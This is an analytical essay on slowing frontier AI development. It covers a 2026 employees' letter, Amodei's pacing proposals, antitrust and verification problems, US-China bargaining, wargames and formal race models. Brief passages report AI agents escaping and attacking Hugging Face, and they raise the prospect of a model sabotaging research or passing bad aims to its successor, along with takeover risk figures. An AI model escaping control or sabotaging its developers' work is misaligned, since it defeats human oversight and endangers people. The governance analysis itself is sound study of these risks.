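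Caution can widen the gap between a company's public models and its best ones. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. That is sensible if the models are dangerous, but it makes Anthropic's public products a poorer guide to its capabilities. If Anthropic released nothing for a long time, a foreign intelligence service might be unable to tell whether the company was holding back a strong model or had failed to build one.

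The speed of progress is harder to observe than any single model. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, which allowed METR to report in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. Governments trying to judge how long they had to negotiate would most want this figure, but outsiders would struggle to work it out from released products.

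Sharing good news about internal models helps AI companies attract investors and staff, but disclosing details helps competitors and invites regulation. More openness can also reduce safety. In some formal models of AI races, developers take greater risks when they can see how close their rivals are.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world had no means of coordinating a slowdown. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing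 automated AI development.

The signatories wanted the option of slowing down if it became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They didn't ask any company to slow down at once, so the request is narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, saying that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

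The signatories mattered more than the wording. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Huxiu found this strange because OpenAI and Anthropic normally compete for researchers, customers, chips and influence over regulation in Washington. It was also strange because several signatories help decide how fast their own companies move, so they were asking the government for something each could partly do but none wanted to do first.

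John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown may stay quiet if she thinks she is alone. After more than a thousand people have signed, she and her managers know that others share her view. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

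### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of agents had pursued a goal with fanatical devotion in the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

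He also explained why he hadn't supported earlier calls for a pause. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He thought current models behave in ways worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first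 step without waiting for anyone else.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release. The most novel proposal was a waiting period during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. The table compares some of these proposals with what Anthropic has done on its own.

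| | Amodei's proposal for all frontier companies | Anthropic's own steps by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | The law would require companies to admit them | It has begun working with them |
| Wait before a new model helps improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Training and release | Government could block either | It moved pretraining of its next models from November to January and paused general releases |

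Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much waits and pauses would delay AI progress, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives its median estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues.

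Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14-day wait. He uses the example of six more generations of Claude, for which the waits would total 84 days.

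Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. Lifland would also prefer an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and doubts that a domestic slowdown could provide enough time.

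### Support from rivals, resistance from Washington

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, all backed Amodei's September call. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had, on the same day, asked for strict limits, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) summarised OpenAI's leaders as wanting companies to prove that their safety measures worked before building smarter systems. But the race continued. Constantin noted that, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

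According to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies in September to "go ahead" and slow down, saying that they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In November he called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition.

Anthropic's choices suggest that a company can't slow down alone without putting itself at a significant disadvantage, which weakens Sacks's first reply. Amodei recommended that every company wait 60 to 90 days but adopted a 14-day wait for his own. The difference roughly indicates how much caution Anthropic thinks it must give up when its rivals don't also wait. Sacks has a point that 14 days is more than none, and that Altman and Musk could have matched it without a new law.

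The charge of protecting incumbents deserves more attention, and people with very different politics make it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the leading company set everyone's pace. Huxiu thought regulation would help the big companies by raising the cost of entry, which is compatible with its view that the signatories of the July letter had seen a real danger.

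Some rules would favour incumbents more than others would. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would define a frontier model as any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. This is a fair criticism of a fixed threshold, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary start-ups will eventually cross it. Audits also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one.

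A waiting period holds back the company with the strongest new model and lets those just behind it catch up, so an incumbent that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to ask for one. But an American law would delay the leader without slowing its Chinese competitors.

### The antitrust problem

The second step in Amodei's September plan raises a problem under competition law. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Each company may choose on its own to produce less, even if it expects the others to do the same, but an agreed delay in building better models could look like an agreed cut in output. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which they had defended as protecting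 public safety.

Companies that do no more than publicly support a slowdown could still face a claim that they had agreed on one with their rivals. A plaintiff would have to show that the companies had done more than express similar opinions. Schulman wanted rivals to learn that they all favour restraint and begin working out how to achieve it, but the risk of a lawsuit still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage this.

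Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Congress already had a suitable bill that month, according to Saunders, but House leaders instead scheduled a vote on who should pay for electricity infrastructure. Opponents of an antitrust exemption saw it as permission to "form a cartel", as The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) put it.

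If regulators don't grant an antitrust exemption, they could still publish guidance on what the law already allows. That would probably be enough for companies to share test results and safety methods. It is less likely to protect an agreement on how fast to develop AI, which is much closer to what the law forbids. A legal requirement would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other. In this respect, companies would find a binding treaty, carried out through domestic law, easier to follow than a voluntary pact.

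### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments want more from AI companies than safety. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers considered a danger to national security. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place, while nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging them to resist, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. A company that refuses a government alone may lose business to a rival, just as it may if it slows down alone.

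Courts have disagreed about the government's designation, which rests on two separate laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the government's action under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

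The dispute matters for an agreement on AI because a developer needs some continuing influence over its models to keep them from doing forbidden work, such as automated research above an agreed limit. If the Pentagon won't accept a developer's restrictions when it is the customer, it will probably want military systems exempted from any agreement. A rival state would then not know what was happening inside the exempt programmes.

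### Could a government bind its own companies?

The United States could probably regulate training runs by law. Congress regulates other dangerous industries, and a rule about training runs would be easier to defend in court than a penalty for a company's opinions. It is less clear whether Congress and the president would agree on such a rule. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, and he opposed a moratorium. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each house to override.

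The veto mainly obstructs rules that come before a treaty, since a president who had negotiated a treaty would presumably sign the law needed to implement it. The companies' support might not help much in either case. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

Enforcement would be difficult even with a law in place. Officials could easily check a ban on releasing a model, because customers would notice a release, but to check a ban on using it for internal research, they would have to rely on the company's records or on people inside the company. Embedded evaluators are the best solution proposed so far, but those at Anthropic are there because the company invited them. Lifland also expects bitter disputes over any decision to block a model, because researchers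 can't yet measure the risks well enough to settle them.

Another state would need a reason to believe the evaluators. If they report only to the company and the US government, Chinese officials have no more evidence than before that an American developer has stopped. If they also report to the Chinese government, American companies will worry about their trade secrets and the Pentagon will worry about military secrets.

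## Which decisions would governments and developers face?

The developer would make the first decisions, because its staff would be the first to know that a new model was much better than the last one. Governments would act later and with less information, and they could not respond to the model at all if the developer had told nobody about it. The table lists the main decisions in roughly the order they would arise, although several would overlap.

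| Decision | Who makes it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose a jump in capability? | Developer | How large the jump is, and what rivals could learn from the news |
| Use the new model for further research? | Developer, unless the law sets a wait | Whether the model is trustworthy, and how much it would speed up the next one |
| Delay work to secure the model? | Developer, with help from intelligence agencies | Who might steal it, and how capable they are |
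| Slow down alone? | Developer | How close its competitors are |
| Take control of projects? | Government | Whether the companies can manage the risk themselves |
| Spend a lead on safety, or extend it? | The leader's government | The true size of the lead, and how much safety extra time would buy |
| Tighten chip controls, or trade them away? | US government and its allies | How much the controls slow China, and what China would give for them |
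| Approach the rival early, or from strength? | Both governments | Whether the gap is growing, and whether verification is ready |
| Fix a trigger for a pause? | Governments, ideally before the other decisions arise | Which measurable signs come before dangerous capabilities |

### The developer's choices

A developer could tell the public about a jump in capability, tell only its own government, or keep quiet. Telling the public gives everyone else time to prepare but also alerts competitors and foreign intelligence services. IFP thinks this risk is manageable for general technical findings, which the leading American and Chinese companies probably know already, but it would keep some specific breakthroughs secret. It recommends that developers voluntarily publish data on capabilities and automated research, and that the law require them to report on risk management and incidents. California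 and New York already have laws on frontier AI, but neither law would have required OpenAI to reveal that its agents had escaped in July.

If companies reported only to the US government, they would protect their trade secrets, but China would not know what they had reported. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests a narrower disclosure in which companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers. Outside auditors would check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on such reports. Without them, a company could use unmonitored chips to break even a waiting period for new models.

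The company also has to decide whether to let the new model work on its successor. A competitor may already be doing this, and a stronger model could speed up safety research too. But a model with bad aims could sabotage the research or train the next model to share those aims. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before the company used it to speed up research. If automated research turned out to be slow, the rule would also delay progress very little, so people who doubt the danger might accept it.

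However, nine months is longer than most estimates of the American lead. If China is six months behind, its best model is roughly as good as the best American model of six months ago. American researchers limited to nine-month-old models would then have weaker AI than their Chinese competitors. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days avoids this problem, at least at first.

The next decision is how well to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a company that can't protect them may lose its lead whatever else it decides. IFP warns that well-resourced states can already steal weights from American companies. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run mainly to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning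 how reliably it acts as its developers intend. IFP quotes RAND estimates that a highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a large one. Frontier developers can afford that, so the lost time is probably the greater obstacle.

The last choice is whether to slow down without waiting for competitors to do the same. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier company might lose no time overall. This is a good reason for a company to slow down a little, but it is unlikely to justify a long delay. If caution always saved as much time as it took, Amodei wouldn't need to ask for a law.

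### Should the government take control?

A government that ran frontier development itself could stop it with a single order. It could also protect the work better from spies and end the race among its own companies. A foreign government would bargain with one party instead of five.

But officials have much less expertise than the companies, and nationalisation would put the most powerful AI under the control of whoever held office. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the government might also use the models in ways their developers have refused to allow. Other countries could see a national project as an attempt to gain a decisive advantage.

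Under IFP's milder proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would get at least $84 million a year, place staff inside frontier companies and report directly to a senior official. This would give the government some of the information it needs without making it responsible for development. Officials would also be better prepared to take control in an emergency.

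### Spending the lead, or extending it

The leading country can use its lead for safety work or try to extend it. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and is about eight months ahead in capability. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. By an industry estimate, stopping distillation could add about seven more months. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.

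Parrack thinks the United States can already give up some of its lead for safety, because compute matters more than a few months of research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Extra chips don't speed up research proportionally, so Parrack estimates that the American company's research is about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. It could therefore keep pace with its Chinese rival even after giving up some of its lead.

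Compute also determines how many AI workers each country can run. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China uses half a unit for research and the United States does the same, the United States has 8.5 units left for other work and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. But the American units belong to competing companies, so if China pooled its compute and the United States didn't, the gap between their largest projects would be much smaller.

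The case for tighter chip controls is that they give the leader more time whether or not it reaches an agreement. The current controls don't fully block Chinese developers' access to advanced American chips. IFP cites a White House claim that the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 trained it on such chips, rented through cloud services in Thailand. If Washington treats the controls as something to trade away in negotiations, allies also have less reason to enforce them, and companies have more reason to wait for their Chinese customers to return.

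However, relaxing the chip export controls is one of the few things the United States could offer that China badly wants. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises both the controls and the belief behind them that only one country can win. A country that is behind may prefer to race if an agreement would leave it permanently inferior in chips. But the United States can't take back chips it has sold. Renting out compute in monitored data centres would be easier to reverse, so it may be a safer concession.

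### Would a domestic slowdown be enough?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much the United States could achieve without China. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". In his September essay, he had hoped to gain an extra year or two for work on alignment. His plan includes talks with China, but Lifland notes that the November essay seldom mentions them. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't explicitly say this.

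Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that researchers, even with help from AI, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead is much shorter than the time needed, so China would probably have to slow down as well.

The first question is how much time the United States could gain by acting alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and algorithms. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, studied the less drastic measure of limiting companies to using 15 percent of their compute to improve capabilities. They estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion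 by about a year, which they expect would be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

By these estimates, the United States could delay for about a year, the lower end of what Amodei wants. A longer delay would require a longer lead. Amodei supports tighter chip controls. In Mowshowitz's summary, he answers the China objection by saying that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. His position is consistent, but it depends on export controls that have so far let some chips through.

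The deeper disagreement is about how difficult alignment is. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation at home reduces it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would produce a similar total:

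1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 percent

The figures are illustrative, but they show how domestic pacing could be very valuable and still leave an intolerable risk. Someone who started from a risk of 5 percent might reasonably expect an extra year to make that risk small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but researchers don't yet know whether similar methods will work on superintelligence.

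Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to do first. Amodei rejects a general pause, whereas Lifland would pause immediately and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Under Lifland's plan, if China needs a year to catch up with a halted America, six months of failed talks would use up about half of that lead. Amodei's approach avoids this loss, but China would have to consider restraint while America is still advancing.

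Lifland has the better argument if the goal is very low risk. Reaching that goal through domestic pacing alone would require researchers to solve alignment in roughly a year, and nobody has shown that they can. But a slowdown lasting many years may not be achievable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, but fairly pessimistic about both.

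Despite their disagreement, the two sides agree on some immediate steps. The AI Futures Project supports domestic pacing even if China refuses to join. Pacing would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy and give American officials experience they could use in a later agreement. China might also choose to follow.

### Approaching China early, or from strength

If China's participation matters, the United States has to decide when to seek it. Anthropic argues in an essay about AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in compute. On this view, the United States should secure its lead first and negotiate afterwards, because a stronger leader can offer and threaten more. By then, it may also have better verification tools and clearer evidence of danger.

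The main reason to start talks early is the commitment problem. As one country's lead grows, the follower has more to fear from what the leader will do later and less reason to trust its promises. Governments also need time to learn how the other side makes decisions and to test ways of checking compliance. But starting early risks trading real advantages for vague promises.

IFP tries to combine the two approaches. Its 23 recommendations cover seven areas, and it chose them to be useful or cheap even if automated research proves harmless. To keep a deal possible, it recommends that the United States:

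- use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth, and begin discussing which verification methods each side might accept
- set up a consortium of government, industry and charities to develop those methods, with shared hardware for testing and prizes for defeating them
- build a data centre in which every important use of the chips is open to verification
- direct its intelligence agencies to find large stocks of foreign compute that nobody has declared
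- work with other countries' AI institutes, including China's, on common standards

Verification work seems the most urgent. By IFP's count, barely 50 people worldwide work on its technical side. Without better tools, a reliable agreement would need large-scale inspections or closed data centres, and an attempt to slow AI research could halt it completely.

The rest of the package partly works against these measures. IFP wants to discuss joint guidelines with China while raising the American compute advantage from tenfold to over a hundredfold. It expects the larger lead to give the United States more leverage and more time for safety. China could just as reasonably conclude that the talks were meant to placate it while the gap widened. The United States could reduce that suspicion by saying in advance which controls it would relax and what it would want in return.

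### Promising a pause in advance

Under one proposal, the United States would promise now to pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed an agreed threshold, and would invite other states to a convention during that month. The threshold would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, and a panel of experts would decide when AI had reached it, guided by capability tests, investment and economic data.

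The pause should begin before any country is far more powerful than the rest, while the others can still put pressure on it. It should also begin late enough for politicians to see that the danger is close and for negotiators to get useful help from advanced AI.

Countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier work and did not try to steal models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and on problems that very fast progress could create, including new weapons, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital minds. The United States would probably keep the final say, which makes the plan easier to accept in Washington but harder in Beijing.

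A promise to pause, made in advance, would turn a gradual process into a definite event that governments could prepare for and voters could understand. The sacrifice also seems acceptable, since a leader six months ahead would give up at most a month of its lead, and less if the follower paused too. In return, the leader might avoid theft, a cut in essential supplies or an attack by a frightened rival. The follower would gain some influence over rules that the leader might otherwise write alone.

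Most objections concern speed and power. If superintelligence arrived within weeks of the threshold, a month would be too long to spend organising a convention, and if progress stayed slow, ordinary diplomacy would be enough. A rival could use the pause to steal the leader's models. The United States might ignore the treaties afterwards if it gained a decisive advantage, unless they included a lasting means of enforcement, such as a joint project. The panel could be wrong about the threshold, or governments could keep waiting for an intelligence explosion while more gradual dangers grew.

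Waiting for a milestone also carries a political risk. The AI Futures Project warns that a government may change its mind in the meantime, or may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until AI has passed a more dangerous one. The group's preferred milestone is the full automation of coding, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030, though some members would start pacing aggressively now.

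A month is too short to invent and install a verification system, so the proposed deadline makes more sense if governments have done most of the work beforehand. IFP asks for less. It wants CAISI to write guidelines with thresholds and planned responses, but doesn't ask anyone to commit to following them. Guidelines would be easier to get adopted in Washington, but they would give China much less reason to prepare a pause of its own.

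### What players did in exercises

Nobody has faced these decisions in full, so researchers have asked people to act them out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing two states and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among AI technologies. It could keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, and a dice roll usually determined whether the most advanced AI was safe.

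Teams often raced until the last turns and then tried to negotiate, but these talks usually failed to satisfy both states. When teams reached a hasty agreement, one of them often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. Some players signed treaties against advancing the AI frontier but secretly kept advancing it. In a large minority of games, states took direct control of companies or formed partnerships with them. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several game years and agreed on strict verification.

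This is the most relevant evidence against waiting to negotiate, and it suggests that a one-month convention would fail without long preparation. The evidence isn't strong, though, because the three facilitators designed the game, decided the results of players' actions, and later helped write the paper from memory and notes. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the frequency of races is little evidence of what would happen in the real world. The failed late talks are more informative, because the rules left players free to make a deal.

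RAND has run shorter exercises. According to Girven, it had held 52 sessions across nine crisis scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per two-hour session. In *Robot Insurgency*, for example, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) had players act as the president's most senior security advisers in four sessions about rogue AI agents.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise closest to an international race. In six sessions, players advising the US president first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's, while those who worried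 most about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

Everyone in these sessions was on the American side, so the sessions can't show whether China would have accepted an offer. No role-play can give the probability of a deal, because players don't have to win elections, answer to an army or live with the result. Role-play is better at showing what people in a crisis would need and lack. For example, the players in *Two Moonshots* wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether a company had built AGI and how long the advantage would last.

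More recent exercises have exposed similar gaps. *Viral Uplift*, a RAND exercise described by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), dealt with AI and biological threats and led to proposals for better monitoring, early warning and intelligence. In the exercises described in Shamir, van Soest and colleagues' *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, governments had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. The exercises suggested that governments could prepare agreements that can be activated quickly, and use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers before a crisis.

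## Can restraint be in the interest of rivals who do not trust each other?

The results of a role-playing exercise depend on who plays. In a formal model, each side instead pursues its own interest, and researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could gain by changing only its own. If restraint is an equilibrium, rivals can keep to it without goodwill.

### A race in which safety costs speed

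*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

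Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

with s never going above 1. Teams are therefore less careful when they have more rivals or hate them more, and more careful when skill matters more than cutting corners (a larger μ).

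Knowing more about the teams' skill can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is barely ahead has to cut safety to stay there. If every team's skill is public, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by e, so a lead of 0.3 between bitter enemies (e = 1) means a 70 percent chance of disaster. The table gives the overall risk when e = 1 and μ = 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team's skill is public |
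|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Neither pattern always holds. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. Making skill public can also be safer than keeping it private if enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when skill is public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

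The assumption that the team with the highest score always wins is hard to accept, since research involves luck. A more important limitation for the study of agreements is that teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot watch a rival and respond, which a treaty with verification would let them do.

### When does it help to know how close a rival is?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added the luck. In their model two states choose how much to invest in safety, with the same kinds of payoff as before, and state 1 wins with probability

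e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here k is a state's skill minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose k is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and over 99 percent if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

Publishing each side's capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but makes them cut safety sharply if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6, and more dangerous above that.

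They illustrate the benefit of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the Soviet Union's real numbers might have prevented the build-up. The example fits the model imperfectly, because much of that race was about building more missiles, whereas the model concerns accidents with a new technology.

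States that expect fast and predictable progress probably believe that m is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. If so, publishing capabilities is most likely to backfire during rapid capability growth. A shared measure such as pretraining loss could show two rivals that they are nearly equal and so push both to hurry. The danger is greater if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, as they could when several companies run frontier models at once. Each state then bears the full cost of its investment in safety but gets only part of the benefit, so both invest less.

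The model's weakest point is its assumption that both states know m and that m never changes. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as physicists learned how much uranium a bomb needed. They also leave agreements out of the model, and note that information may play a different role when a state can make its conduct depend on its rival's.

### Four ways a race could turn out

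In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most hostile rivals consider a disaster no worse than the other side's victory. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a disaster can be far worse even for such rivals, which makes restraint much easier to explain. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, where C is the harm from losing control and can be larger than 1. A win carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused.

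The other two variables, the capability gap between the states and technological uncertainty (σ), both affect who wins. A small advantage in capability or speed is nearly decisive when σ is low, but either state might succeed when σ is high.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible outcomes, which they call worlds. The table gives the values of C that produce each one when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). In the last column, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

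| World | What the states do | Equal states | Leader far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

For equal states, the Trust world is a stag hunt and covers a wide range of C. Once C passes 1.6, a state will pause if its rival has paused, but it won't pause while its rival races until C reaches 8.9. A state that paused alone would give up most of its chance of victory and still face most of the danger, because its racing rival would win about 82 percent of the time.

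A leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, and the follower may see that caution as its only chance to catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more hopeful about followers. In their model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But people may be less patient. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This is only suggestive, because a laboratory game's stakes are tiny compared with a government's.

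Greater uncertainty favours restraint, because speed is worth less to a state that doesn't know whether speed will get it to superintelligence. If σ doubles to 0.2, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C passes about 0.8, and each would pause even against a racing rival once C passes about 2.2. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding about decisiveness. It also means that restraint is harder to sustain under agreements made late, when the route to superintelligence has become clear.

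The word "pause" is misleading in this model, because two states that pause still finish the race, and one of them gets superintelligence with no risk. That is closer to paced development with perfect safety than to a halt. In a real pause, both states would have to wait for the benefits, and nobody yet knows of a pace slow enough to remove the danger.

### How much depends on the 15 percent?

A government that thinks catastrophe means human extinction would probably put C well above 1.6. The result then depends mainly on whether it believes racing carries a 15 percent risk.

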